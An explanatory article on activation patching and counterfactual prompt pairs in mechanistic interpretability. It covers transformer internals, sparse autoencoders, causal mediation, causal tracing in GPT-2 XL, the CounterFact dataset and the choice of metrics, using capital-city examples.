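# Counterfactual prompt pairs: finding what inside a language model produces a factual answer

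## How a model names a capital, and what patching measures

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts a high probability on "Paris". It produces this answer through arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers, not from a rule written by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what each part of that arithmetic does.

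Counterfactual prompt pairs are one of the field's main tools. To explain a model's answer to a prompt, researchers write a counterfactual prompt, such as "The capital of Germany is", that differs from the original in one chosen respect and has a different correct answer. They run the model on both prompts, copy internal values from one run into the other, and check whether the output moves from one capital towards the other. This is usually called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the same technique or close variants of it.

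### From the prompt to "Paris"

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common name like "France" is often a single token, while "Colosseum" is four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching patching to non-experts. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and the running total at one position is that token's residual stream.

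Two sorts of machinery do the adding. In the notation of Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, a layer takes in a vector r_pre and computes

r_mid = r_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

r_post = r_mid + (output of the MLP)

and r_post becomes the next layer's r_pre.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. Each comparison produces a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to combine information from those positions, then adds the result to the residual stream.

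The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one token's stream, and an MLP layer combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

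After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a learned direction for every token in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits. Softmax converts them into probabilities:

P(Paris) = exp(logit of Paris) / (sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

The program running the model then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

In the capital prompt, the model predicts the next word from the last position, where the token is "is". The country is one token earlier. Attention heads are the only part of the network that moves information between positions, so at least one must carry information about France, or about Paris, to the last position.

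Lv and colleagues looked for where this happens in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They made 225 prompts by filling 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries, and converted the vector at the last position into token probabilities after every layer. The country's name first had a noticeable probability at layer 9, and the capital's probability first overtook it at layer 10. Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, attended mostly to the country token, and the more weight they put on it, the further their output pointed in the direction of the country's name (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). According to Lv and colleagues, a late MLP then adds a vector that turns the stream towards the capital, much as a program would call a function get_capital with "France" as its argument.

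Fetching the country and looking up its capital partly overlap, because the head in layer 9 can already map some countries to their capitals through its own weights. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes the same argument-and-function pattern but reports that it disappears when the prompt contains the right capital, since attention can then copy the answer instead. The detailed numbers come from a very small model, though Lv and colleagues found the same broad mechanism in models up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

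### Features and sparse autoencoders

A component here is any part of the model that researchers can change separately, such as the whole state of a layer at one token, one attention head, or one MLP neuron. Features are also components, but finding them takes extra work. A feature is a direction in the model's internal state that is active when some concept is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. If that is right, no single number in the vector will stand for France, and researchers have to search for the direction that does.

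A common way to search is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the internal states of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used it on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from the company Anthropic. Write x for the model's state at one token. The encoder computes how active each feature i is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

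In words: measure how far x points along the feature's reading direction wᵢ, add a learned offset bᵢ, and replace any negative result with zero (that replacement is all that ReLU does). The decoder then tries to rebuild the state from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

It starts from a fixed vector b and adds each feature's writing direction dᵢ, scaled by the feature's activity. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small:

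‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each state from few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The autoencoder learns its features without being given a list of concepts, and researchers label a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly to similar bridges and other tourist sights. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's states. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could include something an answer depends on.

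### Why finding "France" is not enough

Suppose that a feature labelled "France" and another labelled "capital city" are both active at the last token of the capital prompt. Their activity shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use those copies of it to produce "Paris". A "France" feature would also be active in "The weather in France is", where no capital follows. Templeton and colleagues therefore set out to establish two things for each feature: that the concept is present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the output in the way one would expect from its label.

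*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy network in which one hidden unit holds information that has no effect on the output. The network adds three numbers. Its hidden layer has three units, which hold the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and a copy of the last number. The output is the value of the second unit. For the input 1, 2, 3, the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict some property from internal values, would recover 1 + 2 from the first unit without error. Yet overwriting that unit with 9, its value for the input 4, 5, 6, leaves the output at 6. Overwriting the second unit with its value for 4, 5, 6 changes the output to 15.

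Trained networks show a milder version of the same gap. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer, to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, using artificial sentences about bakers who eat no bread and professors who sell books. Probes found information about how the two object phrases related to each other at nearly every location tested. But when the team swapped internal values between inputs, only a few locations affected the answer in the expected way. Probing is therefore likely to overstate how much of the network an answer relies on.

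### The three runs

An intervention settles the matter by changing a value and leaving everything else alone. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs of the model. With a pair that Northeastern University's *Week 5*, a course page on interpretability, uses for teaching, they go as follows:

1. Original run. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store the internal values. The answer is "Paris".
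2. Counterfactual run. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". The answer is "Berlin".
3. Patched run. Run it on the Germany prompt again, but overwrite one component's value with the value stored from the France run. All later computation proceeds as usual from the altered state.

If the patched run's output moves towards "Paris", the copied value carried information that distinguishes France from Germany, and later layers used it. Researchers repeat the third run for each head or layer of interest. They can also copy in the opposite direction, from the counterfactual run into the original one, which tests something different. Many papers call the original prompt "clean" and the counterfactual one "corrupted", although both are valid questions.

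Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the procedure with landmarks. The model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They replaced one internal state in that run, a single vector at a single position, with the state that a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower had produced at the word "Tower" in layer 20. The model's prediction changed to "Paris".

Whether the top answer flips is a crude measure, because a component can matter a good deal without tipping the balance. The usual finer measure is the logit difference:

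logit difference = logit(Paris) − logit(Berlin)

Here "Berlin" is the contrast answer, the wrong answer we compare with the right one. Subtracting its logit from that of "Paris" cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a component that favours names of capitals in general. The logit difference also suits a network whose components add their contributions together. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit difference and, for simplicity, that the two cities are the only possible answers. If the difference was 0 before, the probability of "Paris" rises from 50% to 88%. If it was 2 before, the probability rises from 88% to 98%. The logit difference rises by the same amount both times, while the rise in probability depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when several measures disagree.

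Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs puts different prompt pairs on one scale. The result is the recovered effect:

recovered effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual)

where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means that it brought back the whole of the original preference.

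Take some invented numbers. The France prompt gives a logit difference of +4 and the Germany prompt gives −4. After one head's output goes from the first run into the second, the difference is +2. The recovered effect is

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75.

The model now ranks "Paris" above "Berlin" on a prompt that asks about Germany, and one head's output accounts for three quarters of the distance between the two unpatched runs. The recovered effect can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the patch had lowered the difference to −5, the recovered effect would have been −0.125.

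A patch at one component carries with it the results of everything earlier that fed into that component, so the shares of different components overlap. A recovered effect of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that a component holds three quarters of the knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. If the two prompts differ in only one token, replacing the state at that token before the first layer makes the patched run identical to the original run, and the recovered effect is exactly 1. Replacing the state at the last token after the final layer also gives exactly 1. Neither result helps explain how the model works. The informative results come from patches between these two points, where the effect shifts from the country's position to the last position.

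The subtraction can also make a score misleading. If a patch merely disrupts the computation so that the model no longer prefers either city, the logit difference goes from −4 to 0 and the formula gives 4/8 = 0.5, even though the patch supplied no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and advise checking the separate logits as well. If the "Paris" logit rose, the patch supplied information, but if only the "Berlin" logit fell, the patch may just have done damage. Even a sound score for one component does not establish that a proposed set of components explains the behaviour, so researchers also measure the set's faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside the set (replace its contribution with zero or an average).

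### Aspirin, nurses and sums

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the routes by which a cause has its effect. In a 2001 example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug acts on a disease directly but also gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's total effect passes through it.

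To study gender bias, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators in the same sense, with the prompt as the drug and the model's output as the patient's health. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the change in this ratio divided by its original value. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the word "nurse" and set only that neuron to the value it would have had with "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at the value it had with "nurse".

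Measuring the indirect effect is the same procedure as activation patching, with the patch going into the original run. The measure is also nearly the same, because the two probabilities in the ratio share a softmax denominator. The denominator cancels, so the logarithm of the ratio equals the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she".

Researchers can run a model on any prompt, with any internal value overwritten, as many times as they like, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. This let Vig and colleagues test a model component by component, and they found the effect in few places. In one test on GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 selected attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

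Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component. Geiger and colleagues tested what the component represents. Their method, causal abstraction, starts with a simple hypothesis about the steps of the computation, for example that a network adding three numbers first sums the first two and then adds the third. Under this hypothesis, the inputs 1, 2, 3 give an intermediate sum of 3 and an answer of 6. If that intermediate sum is replaced with the one from 4, 5, 6, which is 9, the answer must become 9 + 3 = 12. If copying the internal value at some location from one input to another produces the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, then that location functions as the intermediate sum.

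For capitals, the standard requires a specific new answer, not just a change of output. If a location represents the country, the model should answer "Berlin" when that location receives Germany's value and "Tokyo" when it receives Japan's. Networks meet this standard only in part. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues found correspondences that held for subsets of their 1,000 test sentences but not for all of them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later formal treatment, extends the method to values that a network distributes over many neurons, as it does with features.

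### Two prompts, two answers, two values

Every experiment of this kind depends on a contrast, but researchers choose different contrasts, and their choice limits what they can conclude from the result.

Running the model on a prompt about France and a prompt about Germany produces two sets of internal values, and patching finds the components that handle the difference between them. It misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, even if they are necessary for the answer. For example, components that register that the question asks for a capital, rather than a currency or a language, will score close to zero on this pair.

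Researchers can also contrast two answers to a single prompt. They pick a contrast answer, say Albany where the right answer is Sacramento, and measure how much each component raises the logit for Sacramento relative to Albany. Because there is no second run to supply replacement values, they either ablate the component or estimate its influence from gradients, which indicate how the logit difference would respond to a small change. This method can detect a component that recognises a question about capitals, provided that the component favours Sacramento over Albany. The result also depends on the contrast answer. A component that merely favours Californian names looks important when the contrast answer is Albany, but might not when it is Los Angeles. Researchers often combine the two designs, as in the study of nurses, which took replacement values from two prompts and measured the effect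 by comparing two pronouns.

Researchers can also contrast two values of a concept inside the model, without changing the prompt. If the prompt names France, they replace the model's representation of France with that of another country partway through the run and check whether the answer becomes that country's capital. They must already have a direction for each concept, from a sparse autoencoder or a similar method, so the experiment tests whether they labeled the directions correctly as much as it tests the model. The method also works for concepts that the prompt never names. When a question mentions Dallas and the answer is Austin, for example, the model may represent Texas as an intermediate step. Researchers can replace that representation with California's and check whether the answer becomes "Sacramento".

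## Rome and Paris: building a prompt pair

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, built patching experiments on pairs like this one:

- "Rome is the capital of"
- "Paris is the capital of"

The same instruction followed each prompt and told the model to answer only with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". Without this list, a model might continue both sentences with "the", leaving no difference between the outputs to trace.

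The pairs came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual sentences, each with a subject (Paris), a relation (is the capital of) and an object (France). For each sentence, the team found another with the same relation but a different subject and object, such as Rome and Italy. They then copied the residual stream at one token from the model's run on the Paris sentence into its run on the Rome sentence and checked whether the most likely answer changed.

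They patched a quarter of the layers at a time, which is eight of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and nine of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. Within each block, they averaged the Paris run's states and wrote that average into every layer. A result therefore identifies a block and a token, but not a single layer. The tokens they patched included the last token of the city's name, the words of the relation, and each of the listed answers.

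Most patches left the answer unchanged, while patches at a few combinations of token and layer always changed it. Li and colleagues filtered the results to reduce this imbalance, so the remaining counts aren't true rates, but they still show a difference between early and late layers. In the Llama training data, patching the last token of the subject changed the answer in 1,101 of 1,203 cases in the first eight layers, and in 64 of 178 cases in the last eight. We would expect this if later tokens have already picked up the information about the city by the last eight layers.

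Patching the original prompt's correct answer in the list ("Italy") changed the output in 1,266 of 1,318 cases in layers 8 to 15. This suggests that the list affects how the model finds its answer. The list comes after "Rome", so the model can mark the matching option there and copy it at the end. The components found with this pair may therefore not be the ones that complete the sentence without the list.

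The team used these results to train a model to predict the outcome of a patch from the original prompt, the token, the layers and the patched-in vector. The model had to state whether the answer would change and what the answer would then be. Qwen3-8B, trained on patches of Qwen3-8B, got both parts right in 64.0% of test cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same patches, scored 54.1%, and Qwen3-8B without this training scored 5.0%. When Llama was the patched model, Llama did better than Qwen, scoring 48.6% to Qwen's 41.7%.

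Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. Their results do show an advantage, but it is modest. When they withheld the patched-in vector during training, Qwen3-8B still reached 59.9%, so the prompt and the location of the patch were enough for most of its correct predictions. Even the best model was wrong in more than a third of cases, so its predictions can't yet replace running the patch.

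### Four rules

The Rome and Paris pair follows a few rules that apply to almost any experiment of this kind.

The prompts should differ in only one respect. If the counterfactual prompt were "The currency of Japan is the", a researcher couldn't tell whether a successful patch had carried information about the country, the kind of question or the sentence structure.

Changing one word can change more than one thing, though. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes the right answer "John", but it also moves the answer from the second name in the sentence to the first. A patch might then work by carrying the name "John" or by carrying the instruction "pick the first name". The prompt "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of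 milk to" avoids this ambiguity. It changes three words of the original but only one relevant fact, because the answer becomes "John" and is still the second name.

Token positions should also line up, because patching usually copies the state at one position in the first run to the same position in the second. Suppose a tokenizer treats "Rome" as one token but splits "Buenos Aires" into two. The fifth token is then "of" in the Rome prompt and "capital" in the Buenos Aires prompt, so copying between them mixes up two parts of the sentence. Zhang and Nanda avoid this problem by replacing the key words with similar ones of the same token length. They built 145 such pairs of factual prompts and recommend this method over corrupting the original prompt with random noise, because a real second prompt is closer to the input the model normally handles.

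The two answers need different first tokens, and ideally each is a single token. For example, the prompts "Seoul is the capital of" and "Pretoria is the capital of" don't work if the tokenizer splits the answers into "South" and "Korea", and "South" and "Africa". The next token is then "South" in both cases, so the logit difference is zero in every run, patched or not. Adding "South" to the end of both prompts solves this, because the logit difference then compares "Korea" with "Africa".

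Finally, the model has to answer both prompts correctly before patching starts. GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of only 49.0% on Zhang and Nanda's pairs. When a model gets a prompt wrong, there may be no correct recall to locate, and the scores can become meaningless. Suppose a model prefers "Italy" to "France" on both prompts, with a logit difference of +2.1 on the Rome prompt and +1.9 on the Paris prompt. The gap is only 0.2, so a patch that raises the difference by 0.1 in the Paris run gets a recovered effect of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. That looks like a major finding but could be an accident.

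### The Colosseum in three experiments

A pair that follows all these rules still tests only the difference between its two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with prompts about the Colosseum. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to detect which landmark is named, which language the sentence is in, and what sort of fact should complete it. Testing each of these requires a different counterfactual prompt.

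| Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt | What patching locates |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Parts that handle the landmark and recall its location |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | Parts that handle the language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Parts that select which fact about the landmark to recall |

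The model may retrieve the landmark's location the same way in English and Italian. If so, the language experiment would miss the components that retrieve it.

Patching between the city and country prompts also can't detect anything the model does before the prompts diverge. They are identical up to "the", and attention carries information only forwards, so every internal value up to that point is the same in both and patching it has no effect. If the model retrieves both "Rome" and "Italy" while it processes "Colosseum", before it reaches "city" or "country", patching would miss that retrieval and detect only the later step that picks one of the two.

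The Italian prompt breaks the rule about token positions because its words don't match the English ones one for one. The natural place to compare the runs is therefore the last token. The Italian answer is also "Roma" rather than "Rome", so the measure has to compare the city's name in two languages.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like these for a first search, because such changes help establish what each component responds to. But to confirm a proposed explanation, they recommend a wide range of counterfactual prompts that change everything the explanation depends on. These prompts supply the replacement values for a test of faithfulness.

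### Which way to copy

Researchers can copy values between the two runs in either direction, and each direction tests a different claim. Copying from the original run into the counterfactual run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the original answer. Copying from the counterfactual run into the original run, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to keep that answer.

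A small example shows why the results can disagree. Components A and B both feed into C, and C determines the answer. Write 1 for a component's value in the Rome run and 0 for its value in the Paris run. In an AND circuit, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1. In an OR circuit, one of them is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a case in which C is simply the sum of the two. Patching A alone then has these effects:

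| Circuit | A's Rome value copied into the Paris run | A's Paris value copied into the Rome run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0 | C falls from 1 to 0 |
| C = A OR B | C rises from 0 to 1 | C stays at 1 |
| C = A + B | C rises from 0 to 1 | C falls from 2 to 1 |

In the AND circuit, denoising A does nothing because B still has its Paris value, but noising A breaks the answer. In the OR circuit, denoising A is enough to restore the answer, but noising A has no visible effect because B alone can produce it. A researcher who tested only whether each component is necessary would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the OR circuit, even though removing both would destroy the answer. Only in the sum circuit do both denoising and noising A change the output.

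Real models contain circuits that behave like OR gates. Some attention heads do little until another head is disrupted, then partly compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disrupting a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6, so the head would seem less important than it is. Patching heads in pairs can expose the overlap, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small make 10,296 pairs.

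A sufficient component may also depend on others that the experiment doesn't reveal. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an invented model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts consist of random words. Copying the neuron's value into a counterfactual run restores "Prize", so the neuron is sufficient. But that value already depends on the head's output, and this experiment doesn't reveal the head. Copying only the head's output doesn't restore "Prize", because the word "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

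Because the Rome and Paris prompts have different correct answers, one patched run can give evidence of both necessity and sufficiency. When we replace a component's value in the Rome run with its value from the Paris run, a fall in the logit of "Italy" is evidence of necessity, and a rise in the logit of "France" is evidence of sufficiency.

Li and colleagues copied in this direction and recorded the new answer as well as whether it changed. They can therefore distinguish a patch that carried the identity of the other city's country, turning "Italy" into "France", from one that may only have disrupted the computation, turning "Italy" into "unknown".

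### What to measure

The choice of measure can change a component's score even when the patch is exactly the same. Take an invented model whose output has only three possible tokens:

| Next token | Rome run | Paris run | Paris run with a patch from Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| France | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| the | 10% | 10% | 55% |

Measured by the logit difference, the patch succeeded completely. "Italy" is eight times as likely as "France" in both the patched run and the Rome run, so the recovered effect is 1.

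Patching raised the probability of the right answer, "Italy", from 10% to 40%. By this measure, it recovered 43% of the difference between the two unpatched runs (30 of 70 percentage points).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another. With P for the original run's distribution and Q for the distribution to compare with it, the formula is

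KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the distributions are identical. In the example, the divergence from the Rome run is 1.46 before the patch and 0.45 after it, so the patch removed 69% of the distance.

All three numbers describe the patch correctly. The patch fully restored the preference for Italy over France, but it also made the model much more likely to continue with "the". Whether that side effect should count depends on the question. The logit difference is the natural choice for finding components that distinguish Rome from Paris. KL divergence is better for checking whether a patched model behaves like the original overall, and it also works when there is no obvious contrast answer. But it counts every change in the output, including those unrelated to capitals.

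The choice of measure can also affect where an answer appears to form, so a researcher who uses only one might put the decisive step in the wrong place. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped at around layer 15 and hardly changed otherwise. The answer's probability jumped at around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. The logarithm of the probability levelled off after layer 17, because the answer was already the model's first choice.

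Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 2% in the counterfactual run. A component that lowers its logit by 1 reduces the probability to about 0.75%, a change of little more than one percentage point. Even a component with a much larger negative effect can't lower the probability by more than 2 points, whereas the logit difference has no lower limit.

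Zhang and Nanda found this when they patched GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier work had identified two heads that lower the score of the right name. Using real counterfactual prompts, Zhang and Nanda detected both heads with the logit difference and with KL divergence, but only one with probability.

Li and colleagues measured whether the top answer changes. This crude measure is more useful as a final check on a large set of components, when we only need to know whether the model still gets the answer right.

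### Prompts of unequal length and long answers

City names often have different numbers of tokens, so a dataset restricted to perfectly matched pairs would leave out many of them. One solution is to match parts of the prompt by their role. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) divide each prompt into labelled spans that have the same meaning across examples. For capitals, the spans could be the city and the relation, so that "Buenos Aires" as a whole corresponds to "Rome". Haklay and colleagues use a language model to define the spans and apply them to a dataset. They report that tracking positions by span gives a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than earlier methods that ignored position.

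When the answer is long, such as a poem, no single next token distinguishes success from failure. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of two whole texts, one with the desired property and one without it, in their 2025 workshop paper *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*. They wanted to find the best places to steer a model, which means changing its internal values to move its output in a chosen direction.

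The team's fuller account, *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026), shows how this works. One of its pairs asks "What is time?" and tells the model to respond either in prose or in verse, so the prompts differ by one token. The model writes a response to each. The prose response begins by calling time an unstoppable flow of events, and the verse response begins with a river without end. The researchers then run the prose prompt again, replace one attention head's output with its value from the verse prompt, and compute

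score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

The model doesn't have to write anything new at this stage. The researchers feed it each existing response and read off the probability it gives to every token in turn:

log P(response) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A head gets a high score if its value from the verse prompt makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one. When each response is a single token, such as "Italy" and "France", the formula equals the logit difference. It extends the same measure to texts of any length, but a long response has more terms in its sum and can dominate the score.

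Sankaranarayanan and colleagues built 50 pairs for each of three tasks: writing in verse, refusing requests, and giving critical rather than flattering feedback. Before the experiments, they used another language model to check that each response had the intended property. This check serves the same purpose as checking that a model knows both capitals. In three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering a small share of heads chosen by this score worked better than steering heads chosen at random or with probes.

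The model wrote their responses itself, but each pair of prompts still matched token for token. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied pairs of prompts that differ in length and lead to long chains of reasoning. Each prompt describes a personal conflict and asks whether its author is in the wrong. The counterfactual prompt adds a sentence in which the user suggests that the author is in the wrong. With the suggestion, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fell from 72.3% to 62.5%, yet a search of 500 responses found only 113 that mentioned it.

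Im and colleagues placed the same finished response after both prompts. At every token of that response, they used KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion. The comparison works even though one prompt is longer, because the response is the same word for word. But if the response has already taken the author's side, both runs continue from that text, and the comparison captures only the influence the suggestion still has at that point.

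They now had a measure but didn't yet know where to patch. They trained a small network that adds a vector to the residual stream at each position, halfway through the model, to make the probabilities after one prompt resemble those after the other. Since the training compares only outputs, the positions in the two prompts don't have to match. In the DeepSeek model, the added vectors removed 47.8% of the KL divergence. When the team instead trained the network to reproduce the other run's internal states, the states matched more closely, but the vectors removed 20.4% of the divergence.

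A trained network might produce the right output in a way that the original model never uses, so Im and colleagues treated its results as suggestions for where to look. The largest effects came from the question at the end of the prompt and from punctuation, line breaks and indentation. These tokens have counterparts in both runs, so the team could test them by ordinary patching. Patching them at the same time removed 19.3% of the divergence in the DeepSeek model and 16.2% in Gemma-4-E4B-it. Across the sets of tokens they tried, the effect was about 2.3 to 8.1 times as large as when they patched the same number of random tokens.

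The tokens they identified clearly matter, but at least four fifths of the suggestion's influence remained unexplained. Some of the unexplained influence may come directly from the words of the suggestion, because the shorter prompt has no corresponding words to patch from.

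## Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL: noise in place of a second prompt

Finding a well-matched second prompt for every fact takes work. In the best-known early study of factual recall, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used random noise instead. They ran GPT-2 XL on a single prompt, damaged its representation of the subject with the noise, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. They called this method causal tracing, and researchers still use it and the dataset that came with it.

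### The Space Needle

Causal tracing uses the three runs of activation patching, but replaces the counterfactual run with a noised one. For example, in the original run, the model completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the noised run, the model turns the tokens into vectors, called embeddings, and the researchers add random numbers to those of the subject, "The Space Needle", leaving the rest of the prompt intact. The model loses much of its information about the subject and will probably give a different answer. In the restored run, the researchers use the same noised embeddings, but overwrite the state at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from the original run.

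The random numbers come from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten different draws of noise for each prompt and measured two quantities:

total effect = P(Seattle) in the original run − P(Seattle) in the noised run

indirect effect = P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the noised run

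Across 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state made little difference in most places. The exceptions were the last token of the prompt in the final layers, where any information that affects the answer has to end up, and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by noise.

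To find out whether MLPs or attention were responsible, the team restored their outputs separately. Restoring the output of one layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs gained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs gained only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

A further experiment tested whether the MLPs at the subject's last token were essential. The team restored a state at that token but held the MLP outputs there at their noised values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had helped only through the MLPs above them. States from higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because the MLPs had already contributed to them. Freezing attention in the same way did not cause a similar loss in the lowest layers.

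Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. To support this, they edited the weights of one middle layer to change individual facts. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) casts doubt on whether causal tracing predicts where such edits work.

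Some prompts also differ from the average. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and a token in "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric", which makes sense because the first word is enough to identify the company. The broad pattern recurred in other models, including GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though attention in the first layers played a larger role in those models.

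### CounterFact

The same paper introduced CounterFact, the dataset the Rome and Paris pair comes from. Each of its 21,919 records lists a true object and a false one of the same kind. One record lists "physics" as Pierre Curie's field of work and "medicine" as the false alternative.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits. If an edit changes Curie's field to medicine, the model should also answer "medicine" when the prompt is rephrased, but its answers about other physicists shouldn't change. Each record therefore includes two paraphrases and ten prompts about similar subjects that share the true object. For the Eiffel Tower, those subjects might include the Louvre, which is also in Paris.

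CounterFact is convenient for tracing because every record includes a true answer and a false one for contrast. But a particular model may not know the fact. In one test of 7,500 records, GPT-2 XL, before any editing, gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 22.2% of the time. Researchers therefore have to filter the records for each model they study, and their choice of filter affects what they find.

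### Where noise takes the model

Noise works for a subject of any length because it doesn't require a second subject with the same number of tokens. Its main drawback is that it can push the model into states that real text never produces.

We can roughly estimate how far noised embeddings lie from the average token embedding. Suppose real token embeddings typically lie a distance of 1 from that average. Noise with three times their standard deviation then has a typical length of 3. In a space with many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to any given vector, so the noised embedding lies about √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 from the average. This is more than three times as far out as a typical real token, in a region the model was not trained on.

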